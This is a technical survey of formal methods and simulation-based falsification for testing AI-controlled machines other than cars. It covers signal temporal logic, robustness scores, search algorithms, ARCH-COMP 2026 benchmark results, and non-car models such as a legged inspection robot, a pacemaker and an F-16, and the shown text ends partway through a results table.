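# Formal methods and simulation-based testing for the safety of AI-controlled machines other than cars

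## Cyber-physical systems and why cars were tested this way first

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system must do and for checking, sometimes proving, that it does so. Simulation-based testing runs a machine's software against a computer model of the machine and its surroundings, and looks for runs that end in failure. Engineers of automated cars have combined the two by writing safety requirements as logical formulas and having a program search simulations for violations. They have also proved a few driving rules safe. Drones, ships, aircraft, robot arms and construction machines now contain neural networks too, but how much of this approach works for them is a separate question.

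All of these machines are cyber-physical systems. *Principles of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Alur, 2015) uses the term for computers that read the physical world through sensors and act on it through actuators (motors, valves, brakes) in a feedback loop. Smart buildings and medical devices qualify, as do cars. The feedback makes such systems hard to check because a program that steers a machine, unlike one that sorts photographs, partly determines what its sensors will report next.

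### An inspection robot as an example

ANYmal is a four-legged robot that the Swiss company ANYbotics builds for refineries, factories and similar sites. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) describes how it walks to a designated spot, takes camera, thermal or gas readings, and checks for leaks, corrosion or faulty equipment. It has legs because these sites were built for people and have stairs. A laser scanner measures distances in a full circle around the robot, wide-angle cameras face forward and backward, and six depth cameras cover the terrain near its feet.

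The software has two layers. Navigation chooses a route to the goal and steers around obstacles, and locomotion turns the chosen path into leg movements. ANYbotics' *Superior Robot Mobility* describes a walking controller in the locomotion layer that was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). The controller learned entirely in simulation, over millions of variations. ANYbotics then tests the best version on a physical robot and installs it across the fleet. Other machines have their neural network elsewhere in the control loop, for instance in the camera system.

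Control engineers call the part that makes decisions the *controller* and the physical process it acts on the *plant*. For ANYmal's walking network, the plant is the body, the motors and the floor. The boundary depends on what is being tested. Someone who tests only the navigation software can treat the walking network as part of the plant, because it responds to the software's commands, though not always perfectly.

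Controller, plant and sensors together form a *closed loop*. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, write one step of such a system as

$$s(t_{k+1}) = sim(s(t_k), u(t_k), t_k)$$

where $s$ is the state of the system, $u$ is the input at that moment and $sim$ is the simulator. Repeating the step produces a *trace*, the record of a whole run. Safety requirements are about traces. "The robot never touches a pipe" is a property of the run, and no single output of the walking network can have it or lack it.

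### Why an accurate network can still be part of an unsafe machine

Dreossi and colleagues use an automatic emergency brake as their worked example. A camera with a neural network detects obstacles, a controller brakes according to the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle, and the plant is the car. The distance must always stay above 5 metres. The usual measure of the network's performance is its error rate, which is the number of false alarms and missed obstacles divided by the number of test pictures. This rate does not account for speed or distance, so it counts all missed obstacles equally. Missing an obstacle 80 metres ahead may do no harm if the network gets the next picture right, but the same mistake much closer may cause a collision.

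Comparing two imaginary networks, one always right and one always wrong, shows when the real network's mistakes matter. If the car keeps its 5 metres with either of them, the mistakes don't matter in that situation. If it keeps its distance only with the perfect network, they do. If it fails even with the perfect network, the fault is outside the network. Dreossi and colleagues therefore count a misclassification as a counterexample only if it leads the whole system to break its requirement.

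The loop can also fail without any component doing something plainly wrong. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe sequences of individually plausible decisions that together violate a safety requirement. Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026), in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, reviewed 247 papers on robot testing and list interactions among software components as a frequent source of failures, along with faults in single components and unpredictable surroundings. Timing is part of the problem, because a robot's components run in parallel, update at different rates and depend on each other's messages. For example, ANYmal might plan a tight turn around a pipe using a slightly outdated obstacle map, then slip a little in the turn. Its shoulder could then hit the pipe even though the map error and the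 slip were each within tolerance.

Learning adds a further problem. If engineers train a network on recorded data and then put it in charge, its actions lead the machine into states that the recordings may hardly contain. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) distinguishes three errors: one that arises while the network learns from a system already under control, one that the network's own actions introduce on deployment, and a tracking error that continues afterwards. The experiments use a simple nonlinear oscillator, so they demonstrate the mechanism but give little indication of how large the effect would be on a real robot. Training by trial and error in simulation, as ANYbotics does, avoids some of this problem because the network already acts in a loop while it learns, although that loop is simulated.

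So a network's good benchmark score is weak evidence about the machine. Zheng and colleagues add that it is also weak evidence about whether the machine fails safely when conditions change, which operators often most need to know.

### Testing, proof and monitoring

There are three ways to get evidence about the whole loop, and they differ in which runs they cover.

Chur and colleagues adopt a definition of testing in which testers run a program on a finite set of cases, chosen from a usually infinite domain, and compare its behaviour with what they expected. A test case has a precondition (the robot's starting pose, map, configuration and surroundings), an input, an expected outcome and a postcondition to check at the end. For a machine that moves about, much of the work goes into writing a description of the situation, called a *scenario*. A scenario for the ANYmal robot lists the number,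 size, shape and position of the obstacles, the start, the goal and any points to pass on the way. The *test oracle* determines whether a run passed. ANYmal's oracle classifies each run as a success, a timeout or a "safety-stop", in which a safety function halted the robot critically close to an obstacle.

According to *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), one test of a complete system can take minutes to hours and may need special hardware or a human supervisor. Engineers often have to repeat the test because the same input can produce different behaviour on different runs. However they choose their tests, they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Dreossi and colleagues note that a colour camera of 1000 by 600 pixels can produce $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ different pictures.

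A formal proof covers every behaviour of a model. Dreossi and colleagues write $M \models \varphi$ when *every* trace of the model $M$ satisfies the requirement $\varphi$. A single bad trace refutes this claim, so finding many good ones is not enough, and a proof has to reason about all traces at once. The guarantee applies only to the model. If the model includes only dry floors, the proof doesn't show that the requirement holds on wet ones.

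The other limit is scale. At a seminar reported in *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026), one speaker said current methods can handle networks of around 100 million parameters, mostly image classifiers. That figure is for proofs about a network by itself, which show that inputs from one set always give outputs in another. The participants agreed that full formal verification of realistic learned pipelines remains out of reach. Physical trials are too dangerous to replace verification during development. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual alternative, which is to simulate the system and treat it as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. Stanford AI Lab's *Black-Box Safety Validation* says this approach trades formal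 guarantees for scalability.

Runtime monitoring checks a system's behaviour as it runs. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, describes it as the analysis of a single execution trace, with little coverage but very precise information about that one run. A monitor does not need to model the inside of the network, but it can only detect violations of some requirements and only confirm that others are met. If a robot must always stay half a metre from obstacles, a finite record can show a violation but can never show that the requirement holds for good, since the robot might break it in the next second. If the robot must eventually return to its charger, a finite record can show that it has returned, but a monitor can never report a violation unless someone adds a deadline.

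Detecting a violation does not prevent it, so engineers pair the monitor with a second controller. In the Simplex arrangement, which Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues recommend, the learned controller runs the machine until the monitor finds that a safety condition is about to fail, and then a simpler, verified controller takes over. Simplex requires both proof and testing. Proof can establish that the backup controller is safe under stated assumptions, but it usually cannot supply the threshold at which the backup should take over, such as a level of uncertainty or a distance. Engineers get that threshold from tests.

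### What favoured cars

A search for violations needs a definition of a violation. According to slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America, "never crash" is insufficient unless its exceptions are specified. No software can stop another driver from ramming a stationary car. Traffic law supplies many of the exceptions by specifying who must yield to whom, and police reports record what happened when somebody didn't. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues describe two tools that use these sources. TARGET uses a language model to turn traffic regulations into structured descriptions, from which it builds simulated scenarios. SAFE does much the same with accident reports, including their road sketches. A refinery has site rules, but it has no public right-of-way code for legged robots and no decades of accident reports to accompany one. Khatiri and colleagues built their starting scenarios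 for ANYmal by hand, using what the company's engineers knew about narrow corridors, doorways and clutter.

Roads also make situations easy to describe. Lanes reduce much of a traffic scene to a few numbers: each car's lane, its position along that lane, its speed and the gaps between cars. Scenarios from different cities then have the same form but different numbers. Roads also make it easier to describe a system's *operational design domain*, the conditions under which it is meant to work. The term comes from automated driving, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* sets out the scope of an international standard that gives car makers a common hierarchy and format for stating these conditions. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft UN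 rules on automated driving called for manufacturers to list geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

An equivalent list for ANYmal would have to include open-grated stairs, wet floors, steam, and hoses at ankle height. For drones, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues name terrain, obstacles, visibility and mission constraints as the things to vary. Chur and colleagues consider robots harder to test than other cyber-physical systems because their surroundings vary so much. The advantage of cars is limited, though. The seminar participants observed that engineers can make current systems perform safely within narrow domains, but that a new region, climate, road type or set of rules still requires extensive re-engineering. A standard format makes it easier to state where a car is supposed to work, but does not widen that area.

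Cars were also tested first because there are so many of them. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that more than 60 percent of new cars in China have advanced driver assistance. These cars are not driverless, but they have sensors. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency forecast of up to three million driverless taxis by 2035. Large fleets can record rare events that no test engineer would have thought of. When thousands of vehicles share one design, the manufacturer can spread the cost of a good simulator over all of them, and a flaw that testing finds in one vehicle is present in the rest. ANYbotics has some of this advantage too, since it installs the same walking network across its fleet.

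Shared simulators helped researchers outside the companies. In one case study, Dreossi and colleagues used a driving simulator from Udacity, an online-teaching company, and trained their network on its images. Robotics also has general-purpose simulators, such as Gazebo, which ANYbotics uses. But these are only useful with an accurate model of the particular robot, including its joints, masses and sensors. The model of ANYmal belongs to ANYbotics.

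Finally, a car in trouble can usually slow down and stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a proposed amendment to the UN rules that specifies fallback to a "mitigated risk condition" and a deceleration of 4 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h would need about 24 metres to stop. Stopping isn't always safe, for example in a motorway lane, but it is a sensible default and makes the backup controller simple. An aeroplane in flight can't stop. ANYmal can, but on a staircase it must still hold itself up, and in a doorway it blocks the way out.

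Cars now also have the advantage of an agreed form of evidence. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving, which take effect in January 2027. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, show that their virtual test tools are credible, and keep monitoring the cars after sale. These rules came years after the test methods, so they are better seen as a result of the head start than as a cause.

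### Seven parts that may or may not transfer

The method has seven parts, and engineers can keep or replace each one, so asking whether the whole method works on other machines invites a vague answer.

| Part | What it settles | In cars |
|---|---|---|
| Formula language | How engineers write a requirement down | Signal temporal logic, a formal language for quantities that change over time |
| Source of requirements | Where the content of the formulas comes from | Traffic law, accident reports, rules on safe distance |
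| Search algorithm | Which simulation to run next | Falsification, the automated search for an input that violates a formula |
| Scenario description | Which features of a situation a test can vary | Road layout, lanes, other road users, weather |
| Simulator | What stands in for the plant and its surroundings | Driving simulators, several of them shared |
| Fallback state | Where the machine goes when something is wrong | Usually slowing down and stopping |
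| Accepted evidence | What an authority will take as proof of safety | Simulation, track and road trials, then monitoring in service |

These parts depend on each other, so even the ones that look portable are harder to reuse for other machines than they seem. A formula that requires speed to stay below a limit for 20 seconds is the same for a car and a crane, and a search algorithm needs only inputs to vary and a result to compare. But a formula can refer only to quantities that the simulator computes, so a requirement about slipping feet is useless if the simulator doesn't model friction properly. The search can vary only what the scenario description contains, so it will never find a fall on a wet floor if the description leaves out wet floors. The fallback state also affects the requirements. Engineers can write "otherwise, stop" if stopping is safe, but for a machine that cannot stop,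 they have to work out what it should do instead and test that manoeuvre as well.

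## Safety requirements as formulas and the automated search for violations

The standard example for falsification is a simulated car with an automatic gearbox. Its inputs are a throttle position between 0 and 100 and a brake value between 0 and 325. Its outputs are the car's speed, the engine's revolutions per minute (rpm) and the gear, from 1 to 4. The gear controller is ordinary software with no neural network, but falsification treats the system as a black box, so it can in principle handle learned controllers as well.

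### Writing a requirement in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) builds formulas out of comparisons such as $v < 120$, where $v$ is the speed at one moment. "Not", "and", "or" and "if–then" combine comparisons, as in ordinary logic. Three temporal operators extend them over an interval, counted in seconds from the current moment:

- $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("always"): $\varphi$ holds at every moment between $a$ and $b$.
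- $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("eventually"): $\varphi$ holds at some moment between $a$ and $b$.
- $\varphi_1\,U_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ ("until"): $\varphi_2$ holds at some moment between $a$ and $b$, and $\varphi_1$ holds up to that moment.

The gearbox benchmark's best-known requirement, AT1, is $G_{[0,20]}(v < 120)$, which means that speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds. AT6a is an if–then requirement:

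$$G_{[0,30]}(\omega < 3000) \rightarrow G_{[0,4]}(v < 35)$$

If the engine speed $\omega$ stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. Operators can also be nested, as in the requirement CC2, $G_{[0,70]}F_{[0,30]}(y_5 - y_4 \geq 15)$, from a related benchmark in which five simulated cars follow each other. At every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between the fourth and fifth cars must reach at least 15 at some point in the next 30 seconds. All these intervals have an end, so a finite simulation is always enough to determine whether the formula holds.

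### Scoring a run

True or false is too little information for a search. If a thousand runs all satisfy AT1, a program that knows only this has no reason to prefer one input over another. The robustness score $\rho$ replaces the verdict with a margin, positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the usual rules, which build the score up from the comparisons:

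$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(v < c,\ t) &= c - v(t)\\
\rho(\text{not } \varphi,\ t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t)\\
\rho(\varphi_1 \text{ and } \varphi_2,\ t) &= \min(\rho(\varphi_1, t),\ \rho(\varphi_2, t))\\
\rho(\varphi_1 \text{ or } \varphi_2,\ t) &= \max(\rho(\varphi_1, t),\ \rho(\varphi_2, t))\\
\rho(G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\ t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')\\
\rho(F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\ t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')
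\end{aligned}
$$

"And" takes the minimum of its parts' margins because both parts must hold, and "always" takes the minimum over time. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one success is enough. For each moment at which $\varphi_2$ might hold, "until" takes the smaller of $\varphi_2$'s margin at that moment and $\varphi_1$'s lowest margin so far, and the score is the largest of these values.

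Under these rules, the AT1 score is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds. A run that peaks at 112 scores +8, and one that peaks at 123 scores −3. Speeds after 20 seconds do not affect the score. The CC2 score comes from taking the largest gap in each 30-second stretch and subtracting 15 from the smallest of these gaps.

Under these rules, a single moment determines the score. A car that touches 119 for an instant and one that cruises at 119 for ten seconds both score +1. Researchers have proposed alternatives that average or sum margins over time, but benchmark results in *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification* (Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues, 2024) suggest that the scoring rule matters less than the search method.

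### The falsification loop

With a score, looking for a violation becomes a minimisation problem. For AT1 the loop runs as follows:

1. Describe the input by a few numbers. Throttle and brake are continuous curves over 50 seconds, so no program can search all of them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven evenly spaced *control points* for the throttle and three for the brake, with smooth curves in between. A test is then a list of ten numbers.
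2. Simulate the car with these curves.
3. Compute the robustness score from the speed trace.
4. Stop if the score is below zero. The ten numbers are then a counterexample, which engineers can replay and study.
5. Otherwise, have an optimiser choose ten new numbers in light of the scores so far, and repeat until the budget of simulations runs out.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give two inputs that show how narrowly a test can miss a violation. With no braking, full throttle at the first three control points and no throttle afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds and passes 120 just after them, so the run scores about +0.4. With full throttle at all seven points, the speed reaches 120.2 at the 20-second mark, for a score of about −0.2. The third control point falls at 16.7 seconds, so easing off the throttle for roughly the last three seconds is enough to miss the violation.

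The way the input signals are described can decide whether the search finds a violation. Fewer control points make the search easier, but they may also rule out every input that causes a violation. Under the gearbox requirement AT51, for example, a car that shifts into first gear must stay there for 2.5 seconds. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for this requirement from an annual competition with two input formats. When entrants could choose the shape of the signals, random sampling found a violation in one of ten trials. When the rules prescribed signals that stay constant and then jump, at most once every five seconds, it found one in all ten trials, after about 20 simulations on average. Sudden pedal movements probably make the gearbox shift back and forth, and smooth signals rarely contain them.

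As an alternative to control points, Ramezani and colleagues also describe a generator that produces pulses from five numbers: period, width, delay, and a high and a low level. Depending on the settings, it produces constant signals, single steps or rapid switching. With an earlier version, they found violations in every benchmark problem they tried, including a steam-condenser model in which the other tools had found none. Engineers have to choose a generator for each new machine, which takes some knowledge of that machine.

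### Ways to choose the next input

The simplest search ignores the scores and draws inputs at random. It needs no tuning, and its results are easy to interpret statistically, but it doesn't use near misses to choose later inputs. A variation that takes little extra computation is to try extreme input values. In *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramezani (2022) notes that these values often lead to violations and proposes a search that tries them early.

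Other methods use the score to choose which inputs to try next. An early example, from *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems*, is a random walk through the inputs that favours lower scores. Simulated annealing also moves step by step and sometimes accepts a worse input to escape a dead end, but does so less often as the search continues. Evolutionary methods keep a population of inputs and generate new ones near the best. None of these methods requires any knowledge of the machine, but they tend to use many simulations.

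Bayesian optimisation is meant to reduce the number of simulations needed to find a violation. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. For any untested input, the model predicts a score and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The optimiser then picks the input with the largest expected improvement, which may be one with a predicted score that suggests low safety or one with a very uncertain score. Fitting the model takes time, so the method is mainly worthwhile when simulations are slow.

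Surrogate models are fast approximations of the simulator. ARIsTEO, a tool for simulations that take hours, fits a surrogate, searches it for violations, and runs the candidates on the real simulator. If a candidate doesn't cause a violation there, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the surrogate. FlexiFal fits a decision tree, which splits the inputs by simple thresholds, and looks for branches with a negative predicted score. Such a branch also shows which input ranges lead to the failure.

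FalCAuN uses automata learning to build a finite-state machine that behaves like the car when inputs are limited to a few values. For the gearbox, the throttle can be 0, 50 or 100 and the brake 0 or 325, with new values chosen every two seconds. A model checker, which examines such machines exhaustively, then searches for a path to a violation. Engineers can reuse the learned machine for other requirements. But FalCAuN does not check everything that happens between the sampled moments, so some of its counterexamples are not violations under the standard meaning of the formula.

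All these methods fix the whole input before the simulation starts. Reinforcement learning can instead choose the pedal positions step by step while the car is moving. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018) gave the learner a reward of $e^{-\rho}-1$ at each step, which rises steeply as the margin $\rho$ shrinks. They made 20 attempts at each requirement, with up to 200 simulations per attempt. For a requirement that capped the speed throughout the run, their two learning algorithms found a violation in 100 and 65 percent of attempts, while simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method (which repeatedly refits its sampling to the best inputs) never found one. For a requirement about gears, the cross-entropy method did best, with 85 percent. Gears are whole numbers, so the score stays flat and then jumps, which gives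 a learner little guidance.

Most recently, researchers have used language models to propose inputs. GLLMPro gives OpenAI's GPT-5 the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the scores of earlier tests. GPT-5 returns up to eight candidates at a time, and a filter removes those that are malformed or repeat an earlier test. The language model adds background knowledge to the search. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues measured the effect of this knowledge with a similar tool and a small model, GPT-5 nano. When the prompt contained only numbered inputs and scores, the model needed 25 simulations on average to violate AT1, and failed in one run out of ten. When they added the formula and the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed", it succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average. The model did not have to discover by trial and error that a car goes fastest with the throttle open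 and the brake off.

The gain may be smaller on other machines because the inputs of an industrial controller, for example, may not have names that suggest the answer as clearly as "throttle" does. The gearbox benchmark has also been public for about a decade, so the names may have helped the language model recall it, and the experiment cannot separate recall from reasoning. With the stronger GPT-5 mini, each round took Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues about 82 seconds on the gearbox model. One simulation takes about a quarter of a second on an ordinary workstation, so a conventional search could run some 300 simulations in the same time. The extra time would matter less with a simulator that takes an hour per run.

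### What the ARCH-COMP 2026 results show

ARCH-COMP compares such tools on shared models and requirements. In 2026, eight tools entered the falsification category. Because most of the methods involve chance, each tool made ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The entrants ran the tools on their own computers and submitted the inputs they found. An independent program then checked whether these inputs were allowed and violated the formula, although it could not yet handle every model.

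The table gives results for five requirements on car models, all with the prescribed input format. Each cell shows the number of successful trials out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those trials. A dash means no result. AT2 limits engine speed to 4,750 rpm for ten seconds, and AT6b is AT6a with a speed limit of 50 for eight seconds. AFC27 concerns the fuel mixture after a sudden change of throttle, and CC5 concerns the gaps between the five cars.

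| Tool | Search method | AT1 | AT2 | AT6b | AFC27 | CC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | None | 0 | 10 (19) | 10 (472) | 0 | 10 (37) |
| ARIsTEO | Surrogate model | 0 | 10 (22) | 4 (982) | 10 (6) | 10 (33) |
| ATheNA | Annealing with human hints | 0 | 10 (83) | 9 (294) | 9 (242) | 10 (92) |
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 10 (31) | 10 (21) | 10 (53) | – | 10 (5) |
| FlexiFal | Decision tree | – | 10 (64) | 10 (265) | 10 (33) | 10 (450) |
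| ForeSee | Tree search and evolutionary search | 8 (473) | 7 (52) | 10 (252) | 10 (3) | 10 (52) |
| GLLMPro | Language model | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | 9 (317) | 10 (1) | 7 (251) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 5 (1,132) | 10 (14) | 6 (782) | 10 (102) | 10 (32) |

Random sampling found violations of both AT2 and CC5 in every trial within a few dozen simulations, so success on these requirements is weak evidence that a search method is effective. FlexiFal needed about twelve times as many simulations as random sampling to find a violation of CC5.

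For AT1, by contrast, random sampling found no violation in any of the ten trials, which together ran up to 15,000 simulations. Only inputs close to full throttle and no brake violate the requirement, and these are very rare in a space of many control points. ATheNA also failed, even though its developers had added a second score that rewards high throttle and low braking. GLLMPro violated AT1 with its first simulation in every trial. CRLFal, which rewards each step according to how much it helps cause a violation, needed about 31 simulations.

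GLLMPro's lead disappears when the violating input is less obvious. Violating AT6b requires high speed early on with low engine speed throughout, so neither full throttle nor zero throttle works, and GLLMPro failed to find a violation once. It failed three times on CC5, which random sampling always solved. GLLMPro used GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, with little reasoning effort, so stronger language models might do better.

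The budgets were not quite equal. CRLFal stopped after 100 simulations, which makes its results more impressive. Ψ-TaLiRo had 1,500 simulations per model, shared by AT1 and the other gearbox requirements. The checker confirmed only eight of FlexiFal's ten results on AFC27. It rejected some of ARIsTEO's inputs for AFC27 because the throttle had to stay below 61.2 degrees and the results file had rounded values just under that limit up to 61.2. The organisers named no winner. FReaK, a surrogate-based tool, did not take part, although in the 2025 competition it had the best result on 20 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues looked at.

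### Signals on different scales

On AT6b, two tools that minimise the ordinary robustness score did worse than random sampling. ARIsTEO succeeded in four trials and Ψ-TaLiRo in six. ARIsTEO's approximation and Ψ-TaLiRo's shared budget may partly explain this, but the formula also steers a search in the wrong direction.

The simpler AT6a has the same structure. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so by the rules above its score is

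$$\rho = \max(\omega_{\text{peak}} - 3000,\ 35 - v_{\text{peak}})$$

where $\omega_{\text{peak}}$ is the highest engine speed in 30 seconds and $v_{\text{peak}}$ the highest car speed in the first four. A violation needs both terms to be negative. Suppose that the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm and the car reaches only 20. The score is the larger of 400 and 15, which is 400. If the engine still peaks at 3,400 rpm but the car reaches 38, the speed part of the violation is complete, yet the score is still 400. The optimiser gets no credit for the progress.

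If engine speed is measured in thousands of revolutions, the slow run now scores 15 and the fast run 0.4, so the search would treat the fast one as closer to a violation. Changing the units never affects which runs violate the formula, but it does affect which of the other runs look close to violating it. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) calls this the scale problem. It addresses the problem with bandit algorithms, which divide effort among several options according to how well each has worked so far. Here the options are parts of the formula, and each is judged by the progress the search makes on it.

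ForeSee develops the idea further by scoring selected parts of the formula numerically and treating the rest as simply true or false, so it need not compare revolutions with speed. A tree search tries different selections, and an evolutionary optimiser then works on the part that remains. ForeSee found a violation of AT6b in all ten trials, with about half as many simulations as random sampling. This is consistent with the scale explanation, although CRLFal, which uses a different method, needed far fewer still. The scale problem matters more for machines that mix many kinds of quantity. A requirement for a robot arm could combine forces in newtons, distances in millimetres and joint angles in radians, and rescaling by hand only helps if engineers know in advance what range each signal will cover.

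### When the search finds nothing

A team using only random sampling would have seen AT1 pass 15,000 times, even though some inputs violate it. Still, if 15,000 independent random inputs produce no violation, the team can say with 95 percent confidence that violations make up less than about 0.02 percent of the input space. A guided search gives no such figure, because it samples where violations seem likely. In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) regard this as a major obstacle to using falsification in certification.

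The Part-X algorithm is meant to combine guided search with an estimate of how much of the input space is unsafe. It begins with the whole space as one box, runs some simulations and fits a Gaussian process to the scores. It classifies a box as safe if even the lowest plausible score in it is above zero, and as violating if even the highest is below zero. It splits any other box and repeats the procedure on each piece. It still runs some simulations in classified boxes, and reopens a box if the new scores contradict its label. At the end it reports an estimate of the *falsification volume*, the share of the input space that violates the requirement.

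The results for AT1 look sensible. With the prescribed input format and a budget of 2,000 simulations, Part-X found a violation in all ten trials, and its 95 percent upper bound for the falsification volume was 0.056 percent. But the bounds for AT52, a requirement about second gear, cannot be right. Part-X gave zero as both the lower and upper bound, although it had found violations in every trial. Random sampling needed 74 simulations on average to find a violation of AT52, so more than one input in a hundred violates it. Khandait and colleagues publish these bounds without analysing them. The zeros may arise because Part-X, as first described, counts only boxes it has classified as violating, and so omits violations scattered through undecided boxes.

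In the theory behind the guarantee, Pedrielli and colleagues assume that the simulated system is deterministic, that its score varies smoothly within regions, and that the settings of the Gaussian process are known. In practice, the algorithm estimates at least some of these settings from the same few simulations. Even a correct falsification volume is a share of possible inputs, not the probability of a failure in use, because drivers do not pick pedal positions uniformly at random.

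### Industrial requirements

Volvo's test engineers keep track of whether a test exercised the requirement at all. A drive that never exceeds 60 satisfies AT1 but barely tests it. A run at 3,400 rpm satisfies AT6a however fast the car goes. In *Industrial Temporal Logic Specifications for Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lidén Eddeland, Donzé and colleagues (2020) explain that Volvo-style requirements come with one or more *activation* formulas. For a limit of 120, the activation formula could be that speed exceeds 100 at some point. A test that exceeds 120 has found a fault. One that exceeds 100 but not 120 is worth keeping, for instance to rerun after each software change, while one that never exceeds 100 is of no interest for this requirement.

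Volvo could not publish its own formulas, so Lidén Eddeland and colleagues rebuilt anonymised versions for the gearbox model. These keep the structure of the originals but are not meant to make sense as rules for a gearbox. AT1 consists of one comparison and one "always", while the seven safety formulas in the Volvo set have between 11 and 1,562 operators, and some refer to the past ("at some point in the last five seconds"). Engineers draw each requirement as a block diagram in Simulink, where they also model the car, and a tool translates the diagram into STL.

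Evaluating a large formula can take longer than running the simulation. One simulation of the gearbox took 0.26 seconds, but scoring it against the largest formula took 2.6 seconds. For a requirement like that, a search method that needs fewer simulations saves time mainly by evaluating the formula less often. Volvo also checks every requirement on every test, whereas most competition entries search for violations of one requirement at a time.

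Extreme inputs also missed some violations. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues ran 100 simulations with all control points at their limits and 1,000 with random ones. In the easier version of the benchmark, two of the seven safety formulas failed only on random inputs. The researchers also made harder versions by changing thresholds and time limits. None of the 1,100 simulations violated the harder version of the formula with 1,562 operators, and the researchers did not know whether any input could.

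## Neural-network controllers in process, medical and flight-control models

Simulink, the modelling software that Volvo's engineers use, is also common in other industries, so some controllers for chemical plants, medical devices and aircraft already exist as executable models. These models take numbers as input and produce numbers as output, so a falsification tool can test them the same way it tests a simulated gearbox. Engineers have to supply a formula, a range for each input and a format for the input signals, but the search program stays the same.

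The ARCH-COMP competition has included models of this kind since at least 2019. *Category Report Falsification* (2019) lists a neural-network controller, a steam condenser and an F-16 fighter alongside the car models. The 2026 competition had these three and also included a pacemaker.

### Four models that are not cars

**Magnet.** A neural network keeps a levitating magnet at a position set by a reference value between 1 and 3. The requirement is

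$$G_{[1,37]}\big(|Pos-Ref| > \tau \rightarrow F_{[0,2]}\,G_{[0,1]}\,(|Pos-Ref| < \tau)\big), \qquad \tau = 0.005 + 0.03\,|Ref|$$

If the magnet strays from the reference by more than the tolerance $\tau$, it must return to within $\tau$ of the reference in at most two seconds and stay there for one second. For a reference of 2, the tolerance is 0.065. A second version widens the tolerance by replacing 0.03 with 0.04, which makes violations rarer.

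**Steam condenser.** A recurrent neural network (one that carries information from each step to the next) regulates a vessel in which cooling water condenses steam. The input is the steam flow, which may vary only between 3.99 and 4.01. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run:

$$G_{[30,35]}(87 \leq pressure \leq 87.5)$$

**Pacemaker.** The device stimulates the heart when it has detected no natural beat for a given time. The only input is the lower rate limit, between 50 and 90. With $n$ as the number of paces so far, the requirement is

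$$G_{[0,10]}(n \leq 15)\ \text{and}\ F_{[0,10]}(n \geq 8)$$

so the device must deliver at least 8 and at most 15 paces in ten seconds. These limits fit the input range, since 50 beats a minute come to 8.3 in ten seconds and 90 come to 15.

In the **F-16** model, a ground-collision avoidance system has to pull the aircraft out of a dive. Each run begins with the nose 63 to 72 degrees below the horizon and the wings banked by 36 to 51 degrees. The search can vary these two angles and the initial heading, but it cannot change anything during the flight. The requirement is $G_{[0,15]}(altitude > 0)$, which means the altitude must stay above zero from time 0 to time 15.

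The F-16 model's controller is a finite-state machine, and the pacemaker model's is also conventional, so only the magnet and condenser models test the tools on neural networks.

The table gives some results that Khandait and colleagues report for 2026, with the prescribed input format. The cells have the same format as in the table for the car models.

| Requirement | Random sampling | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
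|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, 0.03 | 10 (277) | 10 (129) | 10 (53) | 10 (127) | 10 (158) | 10 (76) |
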